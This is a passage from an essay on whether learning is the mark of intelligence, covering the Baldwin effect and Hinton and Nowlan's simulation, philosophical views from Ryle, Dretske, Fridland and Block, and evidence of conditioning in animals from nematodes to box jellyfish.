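- Guppies from lines selected for large brains tended to have fewer offspring, but survived better when they lived with predators. *The quick are the dead* cites this result and adds that wild pheasants survived longer if they had been slow to reverse a learned association. The pheasant result is only a correlation, so it does not show that quick learning killed the others.
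- Grasshoppers that learned better grew faster in an experiment by Dukas and Bernays, cited in *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence*.

Mery also tested the prediction that learning should not evolve where the same choice is always right. He used a similar design but kept the rewarded choice constant, and the flies still evolved to learn better. A plausible explanation is that a population does not start with the best inherited preference, whereas in the simple model a fixed response was available from the start. Until the population evolves that preference, a fly that learns does better than one that follows a mediocre preference. *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004) objects to treating behaviour as either learned or innate, because learned and innate behaviour can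 affect each other's evolution.

### How learning can guide evolution

Learning can also help a population evolve the fixed response that later replaces it. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, although Lloyd Morgan proposed the same idea in 1896. Baldwin argued in *Mental Development in the Child and the Race* that if selection acted only on whole organisms, every change in the environment would kill every organism that didn't already happen to react suitably. But an individual can try many movements and keep those that work. He thought these adjustments helped some inherited variations survive and so guided evolution.

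Suppose some birds reach an island where the only plentiful food is a nut with a hard shell. The birds that learn to crack it survive and breed. Some of their chicks happen to be born with a tendency to peck at the seam, so they need fewer attempts and get more to eat. If the nuts stay the same for long enough, chicks may eventually crack them without any practice. Learning only keeps the birds alive while selection acts on small inherited differences, and it never alters their genes.

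The computer scientists Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, showed this in a simulation with a deliberately extreme problem. Each organism has a simple neural network with 20 possible connections, and it gains an advantage only if all 20 are set correctly. There are 2²⁰ possible settings, a little over a million, and a network with 19 correct settings is no better than one with none. The simulation runs as follows:

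1. Each of 20 genes is correct, wrong or learnable. In the first generation of 1,000 organisms, a gene has a 25 per cent chance of being correct, 25 per cent of being wrong and 50 per cent of being learnable.
2. Each organism tries up to 1,000 random combinations of its learnable settings. It recognises the right combination if it finds it, and then stops.
3. An organism that succeeds on trial g has a fitness of 1 + 19 × (1,000 − g)/1,000. Success on trial 100 gives 18.1, and an organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. An organism born with all 20 correct settings has a fitness of 20.
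4. Organisms mate with a probability proportional to their fitness. Each child gets the first part of its gene sequence from one parent and the rest from the other. It inherits a learnable gene as learnable, however its parent had set it.

An organism with even one wrong gene can't succeed. In the first generation, the chance of having no wrong gene is (3/4)²⁰, or about three organisms in the thousand. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, estimated that two organisms per thousand would find the solution, and reported that his simulations matched this. But his estimate assumes 10 learnable genes, the average for the whole population. Organisms with no wrong genes have about 13 on average, because a gene that isn't wrong is twice as likely to be learnable as correct. With 13 learnable genes there are 8,192 combinations, and 1,000 guesses find the right one only about 11 per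 cent of the time. Averaging over all possible numbers of learnable genes gives an expected 0.6 successes per thousand organisms, so many runs should have no successes in the first generation.

Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, found that successful organisms typically emerged around generations 5 to 15 and then spread very fast. He also calculated the expected fitness of an organism that has no wrong genes:

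| Learnable genes | Correct genes | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 19.4 |
| 8 | 12 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 13 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 5 | 1.3 |

Without learning, an organism with 15 correct settings would have the same fitness as one with 5. When both can learn the rest, the first has a fitness of 19.4 and the second 1.3, so genes that solve only part of the problem can spread. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, says learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. Hinton and Nowlan compare evolution with learning to searching for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close.

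The wrong genes soon disappeared from the population, and correct genes replaced many of the learnable ones, but not all. An organism with five learnable genes usually finds the right combination within a few dozen trials, so being born with those settings would raise its fitness only from 19.4 to 20. After 500 generations, between 6 and 20 per cent of the genes in Harvey's 20 runs were still learnable. He attributed this to chance. Most of the population had inherited the first successful organism's mixture of correct and learnable genes, and selection was then too weak to remove the learnable ones reliably.

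The table also helps explain why learning can slow evolution down. If learners with 15 correct genes do almost as well as organisms with 20, the population gains the last five very slowly. Mery found that learning could either speed up or slow down evolution in his flies. He proposed that it speeds up the evolution of an innate response when it increases the differences in reproductive success between flies with better and worse inherited responses, and slows that evolution when it reduces those differences.

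Hinton and Nowlan's problem can also be solved without learning, although they claimed that this was practically impossible. In *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015) repeated the simulation without learnable genes, and the correct genotype took over the population in 14 of 100 runs, in fewer than 150 generations. A perfect set of genes can spread faster than mating breaks it up, contrary to what Hinton and Nowlan thought. A perfect organism that mates with a random partner has a perfect child about once in 19 matings, and its high fitness gives it about 20 matings, so it has slightly more than one perfect child on average.

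A population of about 10,000 was almost certain to succeed without learning. Santos and colleagues estimate that an extra organism helps about as much as ten learning trials, whereas Hinton and Nowlan had said that a trial could be almost as helpful as a new organism. Learning could still be more efficient, since a trial usually takes far fewer resources than an organism. But the simulation no longer shows that learning is necessary, even for a problem chosen to be hard for evolution.

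Its relevance to real animals is also uncertain. Hinton and Nowlan said the effect would matter little if natural problems reward partial solutions, because evolution could proceed step by step without learning. Santos and colleagues saw no clear empirical evidence for the Baldwin effect. Mery's fly experiments show that learning can speed up the evolution of an innate preference, but choosing between two fruits is a much easier problem than setting 20 connections at once.

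### What a failure to learn tells an observer

A capable animal might fail Romanes's learning test because learning has drawbacks. If the same response has been right for thousands of generations, the animal may have inherited it and gained little from being able to change it. A short life, rapid change or misleading experience could also make learning less useful. Failure to learn does suggest that the animal would cope badly if its habitat changed in some new way, but it is poor evidence about how well the animal copes with the changes its ancestors met. Innate competence is therefore a problem for people who make learning essential to intelligence.

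A fixed response may also have replaced a learned one. This complicates rankings such as Dennett's, which place creatures that learn above those born with their responses, because a lineage could move down the ranking by becoming better suited to its habitat.

An observer can also miss learning by testing for the wrong kind. In her second experiment, Dunlap-Lehtilä let flies evolve for 40 generations in environments where either odours or colours were reliable signals. Each group became better at learning about its reliable signal than about the other one. Someone who tested only with colours would have underrated the flies from the odour environments. Garcia and Koelling similarly found in 1966 that rats learned to avoid a sweet drink if illness followed it, but not if an electric shock did.

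Any animal's failure on a test can be explained by saying that its habitat was stable, so this explanation needs independent evidence. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, point out that such evidence is hard to get, because researchers who compare species must make assumptions about an evolutionary past that they often can't know. Comparing close relatives from different habitats reduces this problem. Mery cites studies of sticklebacks and food-storing birds that found a link between how stable the environment was and how well the animals learned.

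## Arguments for and against learning as the marker of intelligence

An animal may fail to learn because its ancestors had little need to, so its failure is weak evidence that it is unintelligent. The case for learning as the marker of intelligence must therefore rest on what successful learners can do. One argument is that learning is evidence of intelligence. In three others, philosophers try to show that learning is part of acting intelligently.

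### Solving a problem that is new to the lineage

The evidential argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Selection can give a lineage a routine for a problem that its members have faced for many generations.
2. An animal that solves such a problem may therefore be following an inherited routine, however clever its solution looks.
3. Selection can't prepare a lineage for a problem that none of its members has faced, except by luck or because the problem resembles an old one.
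4. So an animal that solves a new problem probably has some ability to fit its behaviour to the circumstances.

Halina gives an example of the second premise in *Kinds of Intelligence*. A desert ant wanders hundreds of metres in search of food and then runs straight back to its nest. If an experimenter moves the ant and its food somewhere else, the ant runs in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the old spot, and searches for its nest there. The ant's ancestors always had to find their way home, but not after an experimenter had moved them.

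Bayes's rule gives the strength of the argument under particular assumptions. Suppose that an animal is equally likely to be flexible or fixed, and that it solves a new problem with probability 0.6 if it is flexible and 0.1 if it is fixed. If it succeeds:

P(flexible | success) = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

Success at a second, unrelated new problem raises this probability to about 0.97. Success on a familiar problem that both types solve nine times in ten leaves it at 0.5. The result depends heavily on how new the problem is. If it resembles an old one closely enough for a fixed animal to succeed with probability 0.4, one success raises the probability only to 0.6.

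Ravens can get food that hangs from a branch on a long string by pulling up a length with the beak, holding it down with a foot, and repeating this until the food is within reach. Food on a string is presumably new to ravens, but pulling at things and standing on them may not be, so it is hard to say which probabilities apply.

A raven that succeeds at its first attempt has also not learned the solution during the test. The argument supports flexibility, and it supports learning only if flexible animals usually get their flexibility from learning. There is some evidence for a connection in people. A 2009 study by Kaufman and colleagues, cited by Halina, found that people who were better at learning associations also tended to do better across a range of mental tests, even after allowing for working memory and processing speed. But everyone in such a study can learn, so it can't show what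 separates flexible species from inflexible ones.

Researchers who study animals often treat learning as a reason not to call a behaviour intelligent. According to Seed and colleagues, whom Halina quotes, they usually define animal intelligence as complex and flexible behaviour that simple conditioning and inherited action patterns can't easily explain. Under this definition, a raven that learned to master the string over fifty trials would not count as intelligent for doing so. Halina rejects the definition because learning by association can produce flexible behaviour. Her objection seems right, but the definition shows that learning a task is not always better evidence of intelligence than solving it without practice.

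### Ryle on habit and training

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) starts from performances that are correct but not intelligent, such as a clock keeping good time or a circus seal performing its tricks flawlessly (quoted in Bäckström and Gustafsson, 2017, *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*). Ryle concludes that an intelligent agent must apply a standard to its own performance as well as meet it. It is ready to notice and correct its mistakes, build on its successes and profit from other people's examples, so its performance depends on how it performed before. Ryle thought that this separates intelligent practice from mere habit, in which "one performance is a replica of its predecessors".

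Ryle can't mean that all learning produces intelligence, because the seal learned its tricks. He distinguishes drill, which creates habits by repetition, from training, which also develops the pupil's own judgement. A child who can only recite the multiplication tables from beginning to end has barely begun to learn them. Once she has learned them properly, she can answer questions in any order and work out how many toes there are in a room with six people. Ryle describes this fuller kind of learning as "becoming prepared for variable calls within certain ranges".

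Habits are less uniform than Ryle suggests. Huffermann (2024), in *Correcting Ryle's Mistake*, cites the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein's study of professional blacksmiths cutting metal with a hammer and chisel. The hammer's path varied little from blow to blow, but the angles of the smiths' joints varied greatly. Even a habitual smoker adjusts to circumstances, for instance by not smoking at a funeral. Huffermann concludes that no action exactly repeats an earlier one, and that habits belong on the same scale of intelligence as skills.

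This is a good objection to the word "replica", but Ryle's argument does not need that word. It depends on whether earlier performances make later ones more suitable, and variation alone does not show that they do. A smith's elbow can move differently at each blow without any blow improving the next. The rats that Adams had rewarded for 500 presses surely never moved exactly the same way twice, yet they kept pressing for food that had lost its value.

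Skilled people who have stopped improving are a harder case for Ryle. A tennis player may have reached her best ten years ago and still judge every ball well. Ryle says such a player is thinking as she plays, because she applies lessons she has learned to new situations. But he also says that in intelligent practice the agent "is still learning", and the player may not be. She fits his account better if it requires only that she has learned. Even then, the argument concerns acquired skills, and it gives no reason why an animal couldn't inherit the ability to monitor and correct its own performance.

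### Dretske on what an inner state means to the individual

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) asks how the meaning of something inside an animal could make any difference to what the animal does. He compared this with a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the pitch and loudness of the sound. An inner state might likewise have a meaning that plays no part in producing behaviour. A bird that learns to avoid striped caterpillars can illustrate his answer:

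1. A certain state of the bird's brain occurs when a striped caterpillar is in view, and so indicates one.
2. At first, this state has no particular effect on whether the bird eats the caterpillar.
3. The bird eats several striped caterpillars and is sick each time. The state then begins to make it turn away.
4. The state acquired this effect because of what it indicated. If it had occurred at random, it would not have gone together with the caterpillars that made the bird sick.
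5. So the meaning of the state helps to explain why this bird now turns away.

Dretske held that what an inner state means to an individual explains its behaviour only if the individual has learned. Inherited behaviour needs a different explanation. Romanes's jellyfish, for example, swims into a beam of light because its ancestors found food there, not because of anything light has indicated during its own life.

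Daniel Dennett disagreed, and Ellen Fridland describes their dispute in her chapter of Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard's *Content and Consciousness Revisited* (2015). Dennett argued that natural selection and individual learning have the same structure. Each begins with a lucky connection between a state and a response, and preserves it because it works. He thought any rule about how much history is enough would be arbitrary, whether it required 42 generations of selection or 42 flies buzzing past a single frog.

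Dennett is right that no particular number of trials marks the point at which an animal has learned, but two things can differ even when the boundary between them is vague. If striped caterpillars become harmless, a bird that learned to avoid them may learn to eat them again, whereas a lineage of birds with a fixed aversion can change only over generations.

The argument has a larger gap if it is meant to show that learning is part of adaptability. If two birds had identical brains, but one had learned to avoid striped caterpillars and the other had inherited the aversion along with the same ability to change it, they would do equally well in any future circumstances. Dretske could still say that only the first bird avoids the caterpillars because of what its inner state has indicated to it. His argument therefore makes learning part of acting for reasons of one's own. It would make learning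 part of adaptability only if creatures without such reasons couldn't adapt, but the second bird can.

### Fridland's derivation of the other features

Fridland defends the broadest claim, which is that learning is the criterion of intelligence and that it explains why the other features seem to matter. She defines learning as a change in behaviour, mental processing or representations that results from experience or reasoning and contributes to the subject's goals. A change that makes a goal easier to reach can count even if it does not make success more likely. Short-sightedness and post-traumatic stress disorder can also result from experience, but she does not count them as learning because they do not help the person.

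Her argument, in outline, is this:

1. Flexibility alone is not intelligence. A driver who stops in the middle of the road to dance the mambo is flexible but foolish. Using a skill in a new setting, or being in control of one's own behaviour, is no more intelligent if it serves no goal.
2. Appropriateness alone is not intelligence either. A student who answers "c" to every multiple-choice question will get some of them right, but would also have answered "c" if the right answer had been "b".
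3. So an intelligent agent must do what is appropriate, and must do something else when it is not.
4. Natural circumstances keep changing. A bird may find a worm that is half hidden, in water or already in another bird's beak, and each situation calls for a different response.
5. Changing one's behaviour to serve one's goals in this way is learning.
6. So learning is the criterion of intelligence. The other features matter because they provide either the change or the success that learning requires.

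The fifth step is doubtful. A street lamp with a light sensor adjusts its behaviour to the circumstances without learning anything. Likewise, a bird could inherit a suitable response to each of the worms. If merely seeing a worm in another bird's beak counts as "experience", then every response to a new sight is learning, and the criterion requires only flexible success. If learning has to leave a lasting change in the individual, the bird can meet the third and fourth steps without learning.

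Other philosophers use much the same conditions without requiring learning. Halina treats flexibility and success as conditions on intelligence itself, and reports that Fridland considers this consistent with her own account. *Intelligence involves intensionality* (Zipoli Caiani, 2022) also names purposiveness and flexibility as the two ingredients of intelligent behaviour. Its example is pouring from a bottle into a glass, which a person does differently depending on how full each is. The person has no doubt learned to pour, but the pouring would be just as purposive and flexible if the ability were inborn.

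Coelho Mollo rejects Fridland's ordering and treats goal-directedness as more primitive than learning. He does not argue for this at length, and says the rest of his paper does not depend on it. But Fridland's own definition gives him some support. She excludes post-traumatic stress disorder from learning by asking whether the change serves the person's goals, so we need to know what the goals are before we can say whether anyone has learned. Learning then can't explain what having a goal is, though it can help explain how a creature reaches its goals.

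### Competence that an animal did not learn

A creature that handled new problems well without having learned how would be a counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires learning. *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, may come close to being one. In 1997 Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson reported an experiment in which a *Portia* on a raised platform could see two routes and a dead spider used as a lure. Only one route led to the lure, which the *Portia* could no longer see once it left the platform. Across twelve versions of the apparatus, the spiders chose the correct route more often than the wrong one, even when they had to set off directly away from the lure and walk past the start of the wrong route.

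The spiders had not practised these routes, so they had not learned the solutions by trial and error. But they had spent their lives climbing and may have learned something useful from it. They also had to remember what they had seen from the platform. The experiment is good evidence that an animal can choose a route without rehearsing it, but it does not show that the ability to choose is unlearned.

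Very young animals have had less time to learn. Halina reports that soon after hatching, chicks seem to have some understanding that one solid object can't pass through another. In a study by Liu and colleagues, three-month-old infants watched a person reach for a ball that lit up when touched. They looked longer when the reach took an unnecessarily roundabout path, but not when the ball lit up without contact. Infants that age don't yet reach for things, so they could not have learned this from their own reaching.

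Halina uses these cases to show that inherited abilities need not be rigid, but she also emphasises how closely such abilities work with learning. Chicks inherit a tendency to approach things that have face-like features or move like animals, and they learn what their own mother looks like. Martinho and Kacelnik showed each duckling, an hour after hatching, a pair of objects that either matched or differed in shape or colour. The ducklings later preferred new pairs with the same relation. They had learned something abstract from very little experience, which they could hardly have done without much inherited preparation. So it is hard to find a real animal whose competence owes nothing to learning.

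The philosopher Jesse Prinz objected to the learning criterion because an innate ability could be intelligent. In reply, Fridland counts a behaviour as intelligent if it results from past learning or can serve as the basis for future learning. On this view, a spider's first detour can be intelligent if experience could later improve how it chooses routes.

But later improvement can't help the spider with its first detour. Fridland answers that a state's disposition to learn is evidence of its underlying qualities. But if those qualities are what make the first detour intelligent, the ability to learn is only a sign of them. This preserves the claim that the ability to learn is evidence of intelligence, but gives up much of the claim that intelligence consists in it.

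### People who have lost the ability to form memories

In 1953 a surgeon treated the epilepsy of Henry Molaison, known to psychologists as H.M. until his death, by removing tissue from both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. Afterward Molaison could follow a conversation but forgot it soon after it ended. His IQ score had been 104 before the operation and was 112 in 1955. If intelligence required an ordinary ability to learn new facts, he should have lost most of his intelligence.

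H.M. could still learn some things, though. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having tried it before. His case is therefore strong evidence against the view that intelligence requires memory for facts and events, but not against the view that it requires some kind of learning.

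A patient who had lost every form of learning, including the kind that H.M. kept, might still find that she has no eggs for dinner and cook something else. Fridland can call this intelligent because the patient learned to cook before her illness. Fridland included past learning in her criterion partly because of more ordinary cases. She remarks that her own gymnastics were at their best in high school, and a person's last intelligent act before death can't lead to further learning. Including past learning would also let trained AI models meet the criterion after their parameters stop changing.

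An appeal to past learning doesn't work for an exact copy of the patient that came into existence by chance. The copy would cook the same dinner for the same apparent reasons, but it would have learned nothing and would be unable to learn. Anyone who thinks learning is necessary for intelligence must say that the copy is not intelligent. Fridland might accept this, since she is looking for a scientific criterion and does not let intuitions overrule it. But someone who defines intelligence as reaching one's goals in changed circumstances has no reason to treat the patient and the copy differently.

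Another possible reply is that the capacity to learn belongs to a kind of creature, and not every member needs to have it. Coelho Mollo says something similar about people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely unable to move. To decide whether such a person is intelligent, we can consider whether they belong to a type that typically behaves intelligently. By the same reasoning, the patient would be intelligent because human beings can learn.

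This reply supports using what we know about a species as evidence about its members, which is sensible when we can't test an individual. But membership of the species can't be what makes the cook adaptable, because a person in a deep coma belongs to the same species and can't adapt to anything. The reply also gives us no way to compare two members of the same species.

### Block's machine that looks up every answer

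Ned Block's imaginary machine raises the opposite difficulty, because it appears to learn but does not seem intelligent. It has a table of every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. To reply, it finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and gives the next line. Block thought all the intelligence in its answers belonged to its programmers.

A small table of stored responses is possible. In the 1970s, American arcades let customers play noughts and crosses against a chicken, which seldom lost. Halina explains that a computer program chose the moves and the chicken pecked a switch when a light flashed. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so a table listing a move for each one could have played just as well. A table for conversation would have to be far larger. If a person could make any of just 1,000 remarks at each turn, there would be 10⁹⁰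 possible sequences after 30 turns, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

A definition of intelligence in terms of observed learning faces the same objection as one in terms of observed success. If you tell the machine that your name is Ruth and ask for your name twenty minutes later, it will answer correctly, because the line it looks up depends on the whole conversation. Its lookup table never changes, but its record of the conversation does, and so does what it is disposed to say next. By a purely behavioural definition, it has learned your name, so an inability to learn in that sense can't be what makes it unintelligent.

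Dretske's version excludes the machine, because the programmers made every connection between a conversation and a reply in advance. No connection formed because of what some state had indicated to the machine. So an advocate of learning can agree with Block, but only by judging how the machine got its responses as well as what it does. The machine doesn't threaten the evidential claim, because nobody will ever meet such a machine. The psychologist C. Randy Gallistel rejected look-up tables as hugely wasteful even for the desert ant's navigation. Halina cites his objection, which is based on a calculation, to support the view that associative learning does not work by storing every case.

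### Learning in moulds, single cells and spinal cords

If learning were sufficient for intelligence, some very simple systems would qualify. In 2016, Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour had slime moulds, which have no nervous system, cross bridges to reach food. Some bridges contained quinine or caffeine, which the moulds normally avoid. The moulds crossed these bridges reluctantly at first, but after several days they crossed about as readily as moulds on plain bridges. Their reluctance returned after two days without the substance.

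This is habituation, a decline in response to a repeated stimulus. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism, also habituates. It contracts when jolted, but less often if the jolts continue.

Some animals can learn from the consequences of a movement without using their brains. In 1962 the biologist Adrian Horridge gave headless cockroaches a shock whenever one leg dropped below a certain level, and they came to keep the leg raised. Other headless cockroaches received shocks at the same moments regardless of where their own legs were, and did not learn to do so. James Grau and colleagues reported a similar result in 1998 with rats whose spinal cords they had cut so that the brain could not control the hind legs. By Romanes's test, strictly applied, the lower part of a rat's spinal cord would therefore have a mind.

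Prinz made the same complaint about fruit flies, which can learn to avoid electric shocks, and about individual neurons. One could exclude the spinal cord by arguing that it has no goals because it has only one way of avoiding the shock. That would be reasonable, but then learning would not be what separates the cord from an intelligent animal. The slime mould is harder to exclude this way because it reaches its food sooner after habituating.

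These cases refute the claim that any learning is enough for intelligence, unless we call a severed spinal cord intelligent. They also make habituation poor evidence of intelligence. A test that few simple systems could pass would be much more informative.

### How far the learning transfers

Transfer is a promising basis for such a test. Boisseau and colleagues found that moulds used to quinine were still reluctant to cross caffeine, and vice versa. This helped to show that the moulds had habituated and were not just tired or damaged, but it also shows how narrow their learning was. The ducklings, by contrast, applied what they had learned to objects they had never seen, and Ryle's child can use the tables to count toes as well as to answer her teacher.

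People may be unusually good at separating what they learn from the setting where they learned it. In *Skill learning and conceptual thought*, Fridland argues that practising a skill gradually frees the parts of an action from their original setting, so that a person can use them elsewhere and for other purposes. She connects this with an experiment by Horner and Whiten, in which chimpanzees and children watched someone open a box using a series of movements, one of which had no effect. The chimpanzees left out that movement once they could tell it was useless, but the children kept copying it. Fridland suggests that children's interest in how a thing is done may also lead them to refine their skills. If so, a habit that wastes effort on one box could help a child with many later tasks, and a test that used only the box would favour the chimpanzees.

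But wide transfer is not always intelligent. In *Modern Times*, Charlie Chaplin plays a factory worker who has tightened so many bolts that he goes on to tighten the buttons on a woman's dress. Fridland mentions the scene as an example of behaviour that does not respond properly to its circumstances. A test of transfer therefore has to include situations where the animal should not use what it has learned.

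Success on such a test would be good evidence of intelligence, because habituation and drill rarely produce that success. But an animal that applies its learning only where it helps is behaving flexibly in pursuit of a goal, and the learning matters here because of the flexible behaviour it makes possible. Anyone who still wants to make learning the criterion has to say which kinds of learning count. Fridland separates several kinds and lets each researcher decide where intelligence begins.

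## Ranking creatures by the kind of learning they can do

Some kinds of learning are better evidence of intelligence than others, so it may be possible to rank creatures by the kinds they can do. Dennett proposed the best-known such ranking in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996). He called it the Tower of Generate and Test, because he thought all adaptation works by producing variants and keeping the ones that succeed. This can happen in a lineage, in an animal's own actions, in its head, or among many individuals who share their results.

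### Four ways round a fallen tree

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the path from an animal's burrow to its best food source. The animal can climb over the tree, go left or go right, but only going right leads to the food. Each attempt at another route takes an hour and carries a 5 per cent risk of death.

Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection over generations. Each inherits a tendency to take one route and can't change it. An animal that always goes left has a 64 per cent chance of dying within 20 attempts, even if it finds enough food elsewhere to avoid starving. Most of the population will eventually go right, but only because so many of those that went left died or had fewer young.

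Skinnerian creatures, which Dennett named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, can also learn by trial and error. A Skinnerian animal tries the routes in random order and keeps to the one that leads to food. On average it makes one mistake, so it loses an hour and runs a risk of about 5 per cent. It solves the problem within a day, while a Darwinian lineage may need many generations.

A Popperian creature tests its options internally before acting. It remembers that there is a ravine on the left, works out where that route would end, and rejects it without leaving the burrow. The philosopher Karl Popper said that this ability lets our theories "die in our stead". The animal saves time and avoids the risk if its memory is accurate. If a flood has since washed away the path on the right, it will make a mistake and have to learn from it, as a Skinnerian creature would.

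Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, use tools and language that they get from others. One of them could borrow a saw, or ask a neighbour for directions instead of working out the route. This lets them use solutions they would never have thought of, but they can also adopt others' mistakes, such as wrong directions.

Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, admits that these levels are caricatures and describes animals that fall between them. One is a rat that avoids a taste after a single illness, where a purely Skinnerian rat would need several. The quicker rat does not consult a model of the world either, and Dennett considers its inherited bias a simple substitute for understanding that is easy to trick.

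### Learning what predicts what

In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2018) asks whether animals always evolve these capacities in the same order. He adds "Humean" creatures between the Darwinian and Skinnerian ones. Humean creatures learn by classical conditioning, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell came before food. They are named after David Hume, who thought that ideas come to prompt each other when they occur together.

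Suppose an animal is born with a tendency to back away from edges, and it lives near a ravine with a stream in it. On a few trips it hears the stream shortly before it reaches the edge, and after that it backs away as soon as it hears water. The animal has learned only a new signal for backing away. It didn't have to discover the response by trial and error, because natural selection had already provided it. An animal can therefore adapt within its lifetime without generating and testing anything, which is a problem for Dennett's view that all adaptation follows one pattern.

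Very simple wiring is enough for this. A neuron that responds to the edge already triggers the retreat, while a neuron that responds to the sound has a connection too weak to do so. Each time they fire together, the weak connection gets stronger, until the sound alone triggers the retreat. Instrumental conditioning, which is how Skinnerian creatures learn, is more demanding because the animal has to register whether the result of its action was good or bad and change what it does next time accordingly. Godfrey-Smith therefore thinks it was probably harder to evolve, though it may be more useful.

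He compared this expectation with a survey by Perry, Barron and Cheng (2013), in *Invertebrate learning and cognition*. They listed reports of classical conditioning in almost every group of bilaterians, the animals with a left and a right side, which include worms, insects, molluscs and vertebrates. The animals reported to show it included the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The few groups without reports included millipedes, barnacles and sea squirts. Researchers had found instrumental conditioning in fewer groups, including bees, crabs, crickets and some molluscs, but not in spiders, wasps or any kind of worm. Every group that had shown instrumental conditioning had also shown classical conditioning, so all known Skinnerian creatures were also Humean.

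This pattern depends partly on what researchers have not found. An experimenter may have used the wrong stimuli, or found no learning and not published the result. Godfrey-Smith treats a lack of reports as weak evidence, but gives it more weight when many people have studied the animal. Nematodes are among the best-studied animals, so a lack of reports of some kind of learning in them is stronger evidence than the same lack in millipedes. But nematodes learn to avoid food that has made them sick, and it is not obvious which kind of learning that is.

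When a rat presses a lever, gets food and presses more often, it may have learned from the reward, or it may have learned that the experience of pressing predicts food, just as a bell can. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs has argued that most cases of associative learning fit either description, and that the distinction needs rethinking.

Godfrey-Smith replies that the two abilities are still different in principle. An animal that could not tell good outcomes from bad ones could still learn that a bell comes before food, and salivate at the right time. But learning that food follows a lever press would not make it press the lever; it could only wait for the lever to go down and then expect food. This seems right, although it does not help an experimenter whose animal has both abilities.

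### Anemones and jellyfish

Godfrey-Smith knew of only one accepted report of classical conditioning outside the bilaterians, a 1975 study of a sea anemone. Anemones are cnidarians, like jellyfish and corals. They have a nerve net but no brain, and their ancestors separated from ours perhaps 650 to 700 million years ago. As late as 2021, *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* described the anemone study as unreplicated and placed the origin of associative learning among the early bilaterians.

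Two years later, Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023), in *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, reported a better-controlled experiment on another anemone. They gave the animals 20 rounds of light and a mild electric shock in 50 minutes. Anemones retract when shocked, and the experiment tested whether they would learn to retract in response to light alone. Of those that had received the light and the shock together, 72 per cent retracted when the light came on, compared with 30 per cent of those that had received them at separate times and about 10 per cent of those that had received only one.

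The most important comparison is with the anemones that received both at separate times. They had as many shocks as the first group, so if the shocks had only made anemones jumpy, both groups should have retracted equally often. An automated analysis that counted only large contractions gave lower figures, 49 and 24 per cent, but a similar ratio.

Box jellyfish provided the more surprising result. In a footnote, Godfrey-Smith had called them probably the most sophisticated animals outside the bilaterians and said he didn't know whether anyone had tested them. The Caribbean box jellyfish hunts among mangrove roots, which can easily damage its skin. It has four clusters of eyes and nerve cells, called rhopalia, each with about 1,000 neurons, according to Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn*. It turns away from a root that looks dark enough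 against the water.

In 2023 Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues put these jellyfish in tanks with stripes on the walls to imitate roots. Scientific American's *These Adorable Jellyfish Show Learning Doesn’t Even Require a Brain* describes tests at three levels of contrast. With faint stripes, the jellyfish bumped into the wall at first, then got better at turning before they hit it. Garm told Science Friday's *Are Jellyfish Smarter Than We Think?* (2023) that neither seeing the stripes nor bumping into the wall was enough by itself to produce learning.

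The team then removed rhopalia from some jellyfish and showed the rhopalia moving bars while giving them weak electric pulses in place of the bumps. After five training sessions, the rhopalia responded to the bars by producing the signals that make a jellyfish turn. They did not if the bars and pulses had come at different times, according to Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain*.

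Bielecki and colleagues called this operant conditioning, a term many researchers use to mean instrumental conditioning. In his earlier review, *Learning in Cnidaria*, Cheng had found no firm evidence of it in this group. If Bielecki and colleagues are right, Skinnerian creatures are not confined to the bilaterians. But the jellyfish were born able to turn away from obstacles, and may have learned only that a faint stripe predicts a bump, which a Humean creature could learn. Pairing a bar with a pulse also looks more like Pavlov's procedure than like letting an animal learn from what it does.

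Horridge's experiment on headless cockroaches suggests a way to test whether the jellyfish's learning depends on the consequences of its own turns. A second jellyfish would see the same stripes and receive the same bumps at the same moments as the first, however it swam. If it learned just as well, the learning would not depend on those consequences. Science News Explores' *These jellyfish can learn without brains* reports that Brembs had a more basic doubt about the study, which was that the team had tested only a small number of animals.

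The table combines the 2013 survey with the experiments from 2023.

| Animals | Classical conditioning | Instrumental conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Bees, crabs, crickets | Found | Found |
| Spiders, wasps, annelid worms | Found | Not reported |
| Nematode worms | Found | Borderline |
| Millipedes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sea anemones | Found | Not reported |
| Box jellyfish | Possible reading of the 2023 result | Reported in 2023, but open to doubt |

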